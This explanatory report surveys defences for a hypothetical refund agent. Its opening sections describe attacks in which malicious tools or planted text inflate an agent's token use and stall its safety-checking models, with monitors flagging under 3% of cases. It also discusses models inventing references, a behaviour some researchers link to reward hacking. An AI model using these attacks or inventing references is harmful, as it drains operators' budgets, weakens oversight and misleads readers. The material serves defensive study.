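*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a malicious tool that draws the agent into a long series of wordy calls before returning the correct result. In the worst case, the model wrote 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87, or 658 times as many. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's output price, that is $0.57 instead of less than a tenth of a cent. The agent usually still completed its task, and monitors that examined its outputs or the whole run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The tests used simple, single-tool tasks in a simulator, so the figures may differ for agents in real use.

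*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tool can run up an agent's bill without returning false or padded results. Truthful status reports can keep the agent checking after its task is done, with up to 93.88 times as many requests. Zhang and colleagues report that *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for the agent framework OpenClaw, measured 6 to 7 times the normal token use in a realistic deployment.

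Attackers can also target the models that check an agent's actions. A checking model reads the same web pages and tool results as the agent, and it may run before every action. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made checking models reason far longer than necessary. Token use per check rose 13 to 63 times across eight models. In a system of several agents, the increase reached 115.8 times, and one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. Agents that shared the checking model but were not attacked directly waited about two minutes.

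These figures measure different things, so they cannot rank the attacks:

| Attack | Highest figure | What it counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated tool results | 14,293 | Input tokens in the whole run | First call of the same run |
| Wordy tool calls | 658 | Output tokens per query | Same query with an honest tool |
| Repeated status checks | 93.88 | Requests to online services | Run without the attack |
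| Longer safety checks | 115.8 | Tokens per check | Same checking model without the attack |
| Slower safety checks | 148 | Time per check | Same checking model without the attack |

The first figure would be much lower if its baseline were a run of the same task without an attack. Even the figures that use that baseline can't be compared directly, because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, the price of a request varies, and extra waiting time may add nothing to the bill.

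### When the cap interrupts the work

A hard cap limits the financial loss from all these attacks, but the attacker can still use up the budget and leave the task unfinished. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that their attack mostly still worked under caps on tokens and tool calls, by consuming as much as the cap allowed. If the courier's tracking service drove every refund case to its $1.00 cap, the shop's employees might have to finish all 3,000 cases that month by hand, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

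Lowering a spending cap reduces the possible loss but interrupts more legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 legitimate workflows with a fixed cap of $0.10, which cut off nine of them, each after nine of its ten milestones. With a limit that could rise to $0.16 as the software verified progress, the agent completed 22 workflows instead of 13. The experiment does not show that verifying progress helped, because a fixed cap of $0.16 might have done as well. The tighter cap saved little, since the average run cost $0.099 under the fixed cap and $0.113 under the flexible one. The cost per completed workflow was higher under the fixed cap, at $0.18 compared with $0.12.

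When a safety check reaches its time limit, the software must either allow the unchecked action or block it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested a 30-second limit on ten shopping tasks. When the software allowed unchecked actions, the agent submitted an unreviewed payment. When the software blocked them, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks instead of the five it completed without an attack. Ten tasks are too few to measure the loss precisely. For the refund agent, blocking is the safer default at the payment service, since an employee can still approve a delayed refund.

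The shop can at least prevent one bad tool from using up the whole budget. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) divide a task into fixed subtasks and give each a one-time budget. The software reserves tokens before every model call. If a subtask runs out, the software pauses it, checks trusted records for what the agent actually finished, and builds a new prompt without the suspect results. Any retry draws on a separate recovery pool, which all subtasks share and which cannot be refilled. As in the scheme by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the retry limit applies to the whole run.

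In dollars, the shop might set aside $0.25 for the delivery check and $0.20 for recovery. An inflated tracking result could then waste at most $0.45 of the $1.00, leaving the rest for finding the order, reading the policy and writing a handoff. Chen and colleagues do not promise that recovery will succeed. If the tracking service is still compromised at the second attempt, an employee has to check the delivery, but the agent can hand over the order and the policy clause it has already found.

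## Grounding that can be checked exactly: quotations, pointers and numbers

Employees who take over a refund case and customers who read the agent's messages rely on the agent to report the shop's policy correctly. Suppose the policy contains these two sentences: "We offer refunds within 30 days of delivery. Sale goods are not eligible for a refund." A customer bought a kettle in a sale and changed her mind twelve days after it arrived. The agent promises her a refund, quoting "refunds within 30 days" from the policy. The quotation is accurate, but the decision is wrong because the second sentence excludes sale goods.

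To assess such a message, the shop has to answer four separate questions.

| Question | How to settle it | The sale kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program looks it up in a list | Yes, the policy is in the shop's files |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | A program compares the texts | Yes, word for word |
| Does it support the claim? | A person or a model interprets both | No, because of the next sentence |
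| Is the claim true? | Someone consults evidence outside the source | No, unless the law lets her return it anyway |

A simple program can answer only the first two questions. "Provable grounding" can therefore mean only that every cited source is in a known collection and that every quotation or number matches the source it cites. An agent could meet this standard in every message and still mislead customers. The standard is useful because it rules out invented evidence, so whoever judges the third question has real text to read.

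### Checking that a source exists

Language models often cite works that do not exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. The five models from 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in only 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often of all 26, but it answered only about half the time. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) considers training as a possible cause, because it rewards answers that look well supported, and an evaluator who does not look up a reference cannot tell whether it is real.

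The evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no steady decline. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, though wider use of AI could explain the increase. But Губайловский reports a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references (*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*).

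Many invented references get past human readers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references fail such a search because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. When biology preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

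In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the commentary's authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs, which identify papers in a biomedical database, into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references do not appear in any public database, so a program that searched for each title would have flagged them before submission. The authors did not need a language model for this, because looking up an ID in PubMed returns the correct reference.

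When the database is incomplete, a failed search is only a warning that a reference may be fake. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and could confirm only 30 as fake. A gate that blocked all 464 would have stopped more than 14 unconfirmed references for each confirmed fake. A search can also miss errors. Zhao and colleagues searched only for titles, so a reference with a real title but the wrong authors would pass.

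The program can check that a cited web page exists by requesting its address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) that 3% to 13% of the addresses cited by ten models and agents had probably never existed. If a page is missing, their tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. Finding one means that the page existed but has gone offline, and finding none suggests that the model made up the address.

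Three models reduced the share of dead links to under 1% when they could use this tool to correct their answers. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, so having the software remove them is safer. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because websites block automated visits.

The refund agent's task is easier because it may cite only documents on the shop's own list. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose their references from a list in the prompt, and in the first round at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched nothing on it. The researchers removed those citations. If the shop's list is complete, software can automatically remove any citation that doesn't match it.

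### Comparing the quoted words

A verbatim check searches the cited document for the quoted text. If it compares every character, it rejects many honest quotations, because a curly quotation mark or a line break is enough to make two texts differ. Most checks therefore normalise both texts first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of medical answers, describe one set of rules. Their program does the following:

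- It converts all letters to lower case.
- It replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones.
- It reduces each run of spaces or line breaks to a single space.
- It removes list bullets, table markup and reference markers.

The program also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the parts around the ellipsis occur in the source in the same order. It ignores parts shorter than ten characters, and at least two parts must remain. These rules would give the following results when applied to the refund policy.

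| Quotation | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "refunds within 30 days" | Passes | Leaves out the sentence on sale goods |
| "eligible for a refund" | Passes | Starts just after the word "not" |
| "Sale goods are … eligible for a refund" | Passes | The ellipsis hides the word "not" |
| "Sale goods are … always … eligible for a refund" | Passes | "Always" is not in the policy but is too short to count |
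| "refunds in 30 days" | Fails | The change of wording is harmless |

The ellipsis rule mattered little in the medical study, where it let through at most 7.3% of any model's citations. A shop that sends messages to customers should accept only complete sentences without an ellipsis. This would stop the second, third and fourth quotations, but it would not solve the problem with the first, because the full sentence "We offer refunds within 30 days of delivery" is just as misleading. The shop should also avoid normalising too much, because if the program deleted all punctuation, "$2.00" would match "$200".

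The check also has to search the right document. If a customer claims in a letter that the shop gives refunds for 90 days, those words are in the agent's prompt, and a program that searched the whole prompt would treat them as policy.

### Letting software insert the quotation

If the model never types the quotation, it cannot misquote. It can instead output a pointer, such as "policy, sentence 14", and ordinary software can copy the text from that place. Willison credits the developer Matt Yeung with describing this pattern, under the name Deterministic Quoting, and notes that it used to require complex code. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a built-in version for all the company's active models. With a policy in plain text, it works as follows:

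1. The shop sends the policy as a document with citations switched on.
2. Anthropic's software divides the policy into sentences, which are the smallest units the model can cite.
3. The model writes its answer and marks, in an internal format, which sentences support each part.
4. The software converts these marks into the cited text and the positions of its first and last characters.

Anthropic states that the feature cites only documents and locations that the user provided. The shop can confirm this by extracting the characters between the two positions and comparing them with the cited text. For a PDF, the feature gives only page numbers, so the shop would have to search the page for the cited text. Anthropic also doesn't charge for the inserted text as output tokens.

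The model can still cite the wrong sentence or give no citation. When a shop uses the feature to extract data, Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for every value. A prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few citations or none, and the model can't cite a scanned page that has no extractable text. So the gate has to check that each reason in the message has a citation.

Citations must be enabled for all the documents in a request or for none, so if the customer's letter is one of the documents, the agent can cite it too. Each citation includes the number of its document, so the gate can reject any citation that does not come from the policy.

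Pointers to single sentences do not prevent the mistake with the sale kettle, but the shop can also supply its own blocks of text, which the software does not divide. If the 30-day rule and the exclusion of sale goods are in one block, any citation of the rule includes the exclusion. The agent may still make the wrong decision, but an employee reviewing the message will see the contradiction. This works only if the shop knows which sentences belong together, and an exclusion may be several pages away from the rule it limits.

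### Restricting the model to copying

Software can also prevent misquotation while the model is writing. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then selecting one. When the model begins a quotation, the software can rule out every token that would make the quoted text differ from the policy, so the finished quotation is certain to appear there. After "We offer refunds within", the software permits only "30", even if the model gave "60" a higher probability.

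The method does not ensure the model chooses the right passage. If it starts with the wrong sentence, it can only continue that sentence or stop. The software should allow the quotation to begin and end only at sentence boundaries, or the model could still cut off a "not". The shop needs control over how the model selects tokens, which it has if it runs the model itself but usually lacks with a hosted model.

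### Fixing the version of the document

A quotation can be accurate when the agent sends it and wrong a month later because the shop has changed its policy. To settle a dispute, the shop has to show which text the agent used. It can do this by recording a hash of the policy file with every quotation. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly create another file with the same hash. Anyone who has the old file can then recalculate its hash and confirm that the agent quoted that version.

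A matching hash does not show that the policy was in force at the time, so the shop also needs a dated record of which version applied when, and the gate has to check that record before the message goes out. Someone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can hide a change, unless the record is digitally signed with a key that person does not have. Hashes can also raise false alarms, because saving the same words in a different file format changes the hash.

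### Tying numbers to records

Numbers need a more flexible check than quotations, because an answer may properly round a figure or write it in another form. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a protocol for this, developed at the World Bank:

1. A data tool returns each value in a record with an identifier, the quantity measured, the country or other subject, the date and the unit.
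2. The model writes its answer and puts a tag with the record's identifier around each number.
3. A separate program finds the record and compares its value with the number in the answer under a stated rule.
4. The display marks numbers that match as verified. It adds a warning to those that fail and shows untagged numbers without any mark.

The rule can require an exact match, or it can allow rounding, a different scale such as thousands, or a small deviation if the text says "about". In Solatorio's example, the recorded growth of the Philippine economy in 2024 is 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The program requires an exact match, so the display adds a warning. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted the number.

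The rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them:

round(number in the answer) = round(number in the record)

If the program rounds both the answer and the recorded value to one decimal place, an answer of 5.74% would also pass, because both become 5.7. A reader would assume that the program had checked the 4. It would be safer to round only the recorded value and require the answer to show exactly that result.

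Solatorio proves that a number receives a verified mark only if it matches the record named in its tag. The proof is simple because the display program adds the mark itself. A tick next to a number in the model's output, or in an attacker's text in the prompt, has no effect on the number's status.

The program does not check the words around the number, so "Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7%" would pass if the tag named the Philippine record. Similarly, if the kettle's list price was $80 and the customer paid $64, the refund agent could promise $80 and pass the check with a tag that named the list price. The shop can prevent this by requiring the refund amount to match one particular record, the amount paid.

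The protocol does not yet cover numbers that the model calculates, such as the twelve days since delivery. The shop's software can do the calculation instead and return the result as a separate record. The model may also omit tags, and Solatorio reports only early experiments on how often it includes them.

Showing unverified numbers unmarked relies on readers to be careful with them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers an interface that showed which claims in an AI-written text had evidence in the sources. The researchers trusted the text less than they did with ordinary citations, but they did not edit it significantly more. Customers are unlikely to be more careful, so the refund gate should block any message that contains an unverified amount.

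For large tables, Solatorio suggests Merkle proofs, which show that a row belongs to a table without requiring the whole table. A program hashes each row, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Anyone who has that final hash can check one row in a table of a million using about 20 other hashes.

### How often a genuine quotation is enough

Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how often genuine quotations fully support the claims they accompany. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. For each of 74 passages, it wrote one factual question, one about a specific patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. Fourteen models from six companies received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

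DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen models, first picked out the sentences that made medical claims. A program then checked whether each claim had a quotation and whether the quotation occurred in the cited section. Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. To test this judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its ratings. One agreed with it in 91.4% of the cases and the other in 88.6%. Both confirmed all 30 cases that it had rated fully supported, so in this sample it erred only by being too strict.

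The table gives results for six of the models as shares of all the claims they made.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
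| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

With the original prompt, the best models fully supported about 75% of their claims with exact evidence. Claude Opus 5 never misquoted, but its quotations usually covered only part of the claim. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation supported only the aspirin and didn't mention the twelfth week. Long sentences explain some of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, but Opus 5 also scored lower on claims of similar length.

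Most of the missing evidence was in the sections that the models had read. When DeepSeek V4 Flash searched those sections for further quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Evidence was missing partly because the original prompt asked for a short passage. The last column shows the results when the prompt asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim. A shop can make the same change to its prompt at little cost.

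These were favourable conditions, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. A fully supported claim can still be wrong, since a guideline may be out of date. The percentages also depend on which model is the judge. Of the claims for which GPT-5.4 gave a genuine quotation, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 76.9% as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 gave that rating to 64.1%.

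## Judging whether a source supports a claim

After a program confirms that a quotation is genuine, the shop still has to decide whether it supports the claim. With 3,000 cases a month, it can't have an employee read every message, so it would usually have a model make this decision, called a support judgement. The software around this judge typically works in four steps, each of which can introduce errors: it splits the answer into claims, finds passages relevant to each claim, asks the judge whether they support it, and deletes, rewrites or withholds whatever fails.

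### Splitting answers and finding passages

Suppose the refund agent writes, "We will refund the kettle if it arrived damaged, and we pay the return postage." If the software splits this too finely, it may produce the claim "We will refund the kettle", which leaves out the condition. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, lists such incomplete claims among the typical faults of splitting, along with claims that make no sense out of context. If the software doesn't split the sentence at all, the judge may read the policy's clause on damaged goods and accept the whole sentence, although the policy doesn't mention postage. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found compound claims that passed on partial evidence.

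Splitting can also lower accuracy even when it works as intended. *AtomCite* (2026) checks page citations in long documents, and adding a splitting stage made it 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate. A split claim passes only if every part passes, so the judge's errors add up. If its errors are independent, a judge that recognises each supported fact 95% of the time will accept a sentence with five such facts only 77% of the time.

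*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier studies disagreed about splitting claims into parts. The study used 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. Splitting helped considerably when each part came with evidence a person had selected for it. When the software repeated all the evidence after every part, splitting did not help and often made the results worse. The shop can avoid much of this problem by having the agent put one reason in each sentence and cite a clause for it.

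Finding the right passage is easier than judging whether it supports a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 1,375 cases from research papers in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. BM25, a standard program that ranks passages by shared words, put the right passage first in 69% of cases and among the top five in 87%. But it cannot tell support from contradiction, because a passage that refutes a claim uses much the same words as one that supports it. Judging support also requires the whole passage. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting passages off at a fixed length makes the share of unsupported claims look several times higher than it is.

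### How often the judges are wrong

Models add unsupported material even when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a summarising test by the company Vectara in October 2026. Hobbs and Hinson study the judges that check whether a source supports a claim, using LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims that people have compared with a source document. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so a judge that accepts every claim scores 50%.

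The best judges, GauntletScore (which combines three models) and the top single model on the benchmark's public ranking, both scored 79.5%. Scores across the benchmark's eleven collections ranged from 60% on one set of experts' questions to 91% on the easiest collection. Two of GauntletScore's three models, tested alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones.

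If 10% of the shop's 3,000 monthly messages gave an unsupported reason, a judge with these rates would stop 201 of those 300 and let 99 through. It would also stop 297 of the 2,700 good messages, so about six in ten of the messages that reached an employee would be good.

Agreement between two judges can identify the easy cases. When both fast models in GauntletScore were highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. Their agreement settled only a fifth of the claims, and the rest needed a slower, more expensive model.

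Judges also differ in how strict they are. Goo and colleagues compared five on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Because of these differences, about 3% of the citations in the same set of answers appeared unsupported under the most lenient judge and up to 18% under the strictest. Among three of the judges, one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. A vendor's claim that "only 3% of citations are unsupported" therefore means little unless the vendor names the judge. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that these three judges caught the same share of bad citations, the judges performed about equally well, so the cheapest was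 good enough.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, also found no benefit from paying more. They planted errors in a long report and had eight judges check its 624 pairs of claims and citations. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences between judges on factual support were within the margin of error. Together, the eight rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the crude ones, such as an inserted "not". Their main fault was that they were too strict, rejecting between 18% and 47% of the good citations.

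The catch rate here is much higher than the 67% on LLM-AggreFact. One likely reason is that planted errors are easier to spot than those models make on their own. The test also used only one report, so the exact rates may not carry over to other texts.

A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that MiniCheck, a specialised judge, scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact but 50.0%, no better than chance, on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Some measured errors also come from faults in the benchmarks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong labels and ambiguous cases in widely used test sets, and removed or corrected them before ranking judges. The shop would learn more from testing judges on a few hundred of its own messages, labelled by employees who know the policy.

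### Deleting, rewriting or withholding

Deleting an unsupported claim costs little but can change the meaning of what remains. Take a message that reads, "You have 30 days to return the kettle. Sale goods are excluded." If the judge wrongly rejects the second sentence and it is deleted, the message promises a return even if the kettle was on sale, which the agent never did. Rewriting the message avoids this problem, but the shop has to reserve money for another check on the new text.

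The guard by Goo and colleagues first looks for another passage that supports the claim. If it finds one, it changes the citation and leaves the sentence alone. Otherwise, it marks the citation as unverified for a person to review. In real answers from research agents, most of the claims that deserved a flag had no supporting passage. For a message about money, the safest choice is to withhold it. The agent passes the case to an employee, along with the rejected claim and the clause it cited.

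### Choosing the cut by conformal calibration

Many judges return a score instead of a yes or no, so the operator has to choose the score at which a claim counts as supported. Conformal calibration sets this cutoff from labelled examples and provides a statistical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced its use for filtering the claims in a model's answer.

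The first step is to find each example's safe cut, which is the lowest cut that removes all of its unsupported claims. Consider one past answer from the refund agent:

| Claim | Score | Supported by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| We refund damaged goods | 0.95 | Yes |
| You have 30 days from delivery | 0.90 | Yes |
| We pay the return postage | 0.70 | No |
| You need to send a photo | 0.60 | Yes |

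If the filter keeps only claims that score above the cut, the safe cut for this answer is 0.70. It also removes the correct claim about the photo, because that claim scored even lower. An answer without unsupported claims has a safe cut of zero. For a 90% guarantee, the shop then does the following:

1. It collects 99 past answers, and employees label every claim in them.
2. It works out the safe cut of each answer and sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest.
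3. It takes the 90th smallest value as the cut for all future answers.
4. In each new answer, the software deletes every claim that does not score above this cut.

The proof needs only counting. The new answer has a safe cut too, although nobody knows it. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its safe cut is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th smallest old value, so the filter removes every unsupported claim. In general, with n examples and a permitted error rate α, the shop takes the value at position

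k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 95% and 99 examples, that is the 95th smallest. With only 18 examples the formula asks for the 19th, which does not exist, and this is where the minimum of 19 examples in Ray's experiments comes from.

The argument depends on the cases being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, but with random scores the filter would have to delete almost everything to meet it.

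### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over many cases, so it does not apply to any particular answer. If the remaining 10% all concerned sale goods, customers who bought in a sale could get wrong information most of the time while the overall rate stayed at 90%. The filter also reproduces any mistake the employees made about the policy when they labelled the examples.

The average is also taken over all the sets of examples the shop might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a cutoff that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 labelled answers in half 1,000 times, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it. The measured rate varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the true rate would still vary by about 3 points between sets.

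How much content the filter deletes depends on the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained it. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies from memory, fewer than a third were free of errors. Filtering raised the error-free share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On real search queries, filtering raised the error-free share from roughly 75% to about 90% and removed a quarter of the claims.

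### Claim filtering with retrieved documents

An agent that reads documents makes fewer errors before filtering, but the filter can still remove most of its claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested systems that search several times before answering, using combinations of two models and three question sets. Without a filter, 56% to 76% of the answers were fully supported. With a target of 95%, the filter raised that share to between 96% and 97% but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

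An empty answer contains no unsupported claim, so it counts as a success. The table shows how this affects GPT-4o mini's results on two sets of questions.

| Target | TriviaQA: answers not empty | TriviaQA: fully supported among these | Natural Questions: answers not empty | Natural Questions: fully supported among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 81% | 65% | 70% |
| 90% | 78% | 90% | 32% | 74% |
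| 95% | 48% | 95% | 10% | 72% |

On Natural Questions, the filter met the 95% target by deleting nine out of ten answers, and the remaining answers were no more reliable than those kept at the 80% target. The reliability estimate at the 95% target is imprecise because each test split had only about three answers left. The scores were also crude because they measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved text, and a false claim can be very similar to the sentence it distorts. Anyone who tries this method should therefore check how many of the non-empty answers are fully supported.

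The guarantee can fail when the new cases differ from the examples. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the examples restored the guarantee, but left many more answers empty. They also found that small models trained to recognise whether one text follows from another scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

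Goo and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples can matter. They used the same counting argument to choose a threshold that should catch 90% of unsupported citations. Their unsupported examples were easy to recognise because they used passages from elsewhere in the same paper. The threshold caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported, where the passage was on the right topic. Setting the threshold with harder examples like these restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more citations.

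For the refund agent, the examples of wrong citations should include the 30-day rule cited for a sale kettle, because the agent makes that kind of mistake. A clause on delivery times would be too easy to recognize as wrong. The shop would also need new examples whenever it changed its policy or its model, and perhaps before each big sale.

### Checking an answer by logic

A logical check replaces the judge's score with a proof. The software translates the policy and the answer into formulas, and a program called a solver tests whether they can all be true together. For the sale kettle, the formulas might be:

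- Policy: refund ↔ (days since delivery ≤ 30) and not (sale item)
- Facts: days since delivery = 12, sale item = true
- The agent's message: refund = true

No assignment of values satisfies all three lines, so the solver reports a contradiction and the gate blocks the message. The verbatim check missed this error. If the agent refuses the refund, the solver can prove the refusal correct by showing that a refund would contradict the policy. If the record does not show whether the kettle was on sale, both answers are possible, and the gate should escalate the case.

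Amazon Web Services sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks. It turns a company's policy document into logical rules that the company can inspect and edit, then tests a model's answers against them. Inspection matters because the solver works only with the formulas. If the translation omits the rule excluding sale goods, the solver will prove that the customer is owed a refund. The policy can also be ambiguous. "Sale goods are not eligible" may or may not apply to a sale kettle that arrives broken, and whoever writes the formula has to choose.

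The shop translates its policy once, so a careful employee can check the result. Messages are harder to check, because each one needs its own translation and nobody has time to review it. A model has to classify "I'll see what we can do about a refund" as a promise or not. The shop can reduce the risk of mistranslation by having the agent fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the decision and the policy clause, and having ordinary software write the message from the form.

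*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) explicitly separates proof from judgement. Models split the answer into claims and decide whether each passage supports or contradicts a claim. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies what the software computes from those decisions. Of the 46 statements it checks, 17 need no assumptions. The others rest on named assumptions, and five of those assumptions, including the ones about splitting and support, will always depend on a model or a person being right. The proof does not make these decisions more accurate, but a reviewer can see which ones a result depends on.

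One of these certificates addresses a weakness of scores that count only support. Koomullil describes a medical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation, although the drug's label contradicts one of the recommendation's claims. The certificate records support and contradiction separately, and the gate blocks an answer if too much of it is contradicted. In a test with planted contradictions, the gate caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. A method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch them all. Koomullil revised the test's hypotheses several times before the final run, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on these figures.

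### The passage that produced the answer

A citation can support an answer even if the model didn't use the cited text to produce it. The model may answer from memory and then find a sentence that fits, or use one clause and cite another. The customer may not care, but an employee looking for the cause of a mistake needs the text that the agent relied on.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test of whether source sentences support a model's answer. They ask the model which sentences its answer came from, then repeat the question with only those sentences as the source. If the answer changes, the sentences were not sufficient evidence. Across five sets of 500 questions, the sentences the models named failed this test 26% of the time for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. They summarise this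 as "roughly half", which fits only Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Their software, BLIP, searches for evidence that passes. It works with any model because it only needs to ask questions and compare answers:

1. It asks the question on the full text and records the answer.
2. It ranks parts of the text by relevance and looks for a small selection that gives the same answer.
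3. It removes further sentences from the selection for as long as the answer stays the same, and stops when removing any one of those left would change it.

Starting from the whole document and removing one sentence at a time would also work, but for texts of about 9,000 tokens it took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP costs about as much as asking the question once more. Lin and colleagues developed it partly for journalists who extract police officers' names from about 1.5 million pages of use-of-force records. A reporter can check a few sentences much faster than a 35-page file.

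The evidence always reproduces the answer, but when answers are free-form text, a model has to judge whether two of them mean the same thing. In tests on pairs of sentences, such models were right about 94% of the time. The method also doesn't show whether the answer is correct. If the agent wrongly promises a refund for the sale kettle, the smallest sufficient evidence may be the sentence "We offer refunds within 30 days of delivery". An employee who sees only that sentence would probably approve the refund. The result is more useful for diagnosing the error, since it suggests that the agent ignored the exclusion.

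Reproducing an answer also doesn't prove that the first run used the same text. Two clauses might each be enough to produce the answer, and a model may give it from training without any source. Running the question once without a document would reveal whether the model can answer from training alone.

Some systems avoid the question by adding citations after the answer is finished. A 2025 comparison of this method with citing during writing, described in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), found a consistent trade-off between the share of claims that get a citation and the share of citations that are correct. Citations added afterwards give readers something to check, but they come from a search for support and don't show how the model reached its answer. More searching does not reliably help either. According to Leung and colleagues, the experiments in *Cited but Not Verified* showed factual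 support falling by about 42% as research agents went from 2 tool calls to 150.

### Sources that are wrong, outdated or planted

All these methods compare an answer with a source without checking the source itself. Goo and colleagues confirmed this by applying their judge to 843 medical questions with known answers. Its verdicts agreed with those answers hardly more often than chance. The researchers had expected this, because the judge checks whether a passage supports a claim and cannot check whether the claim is true.

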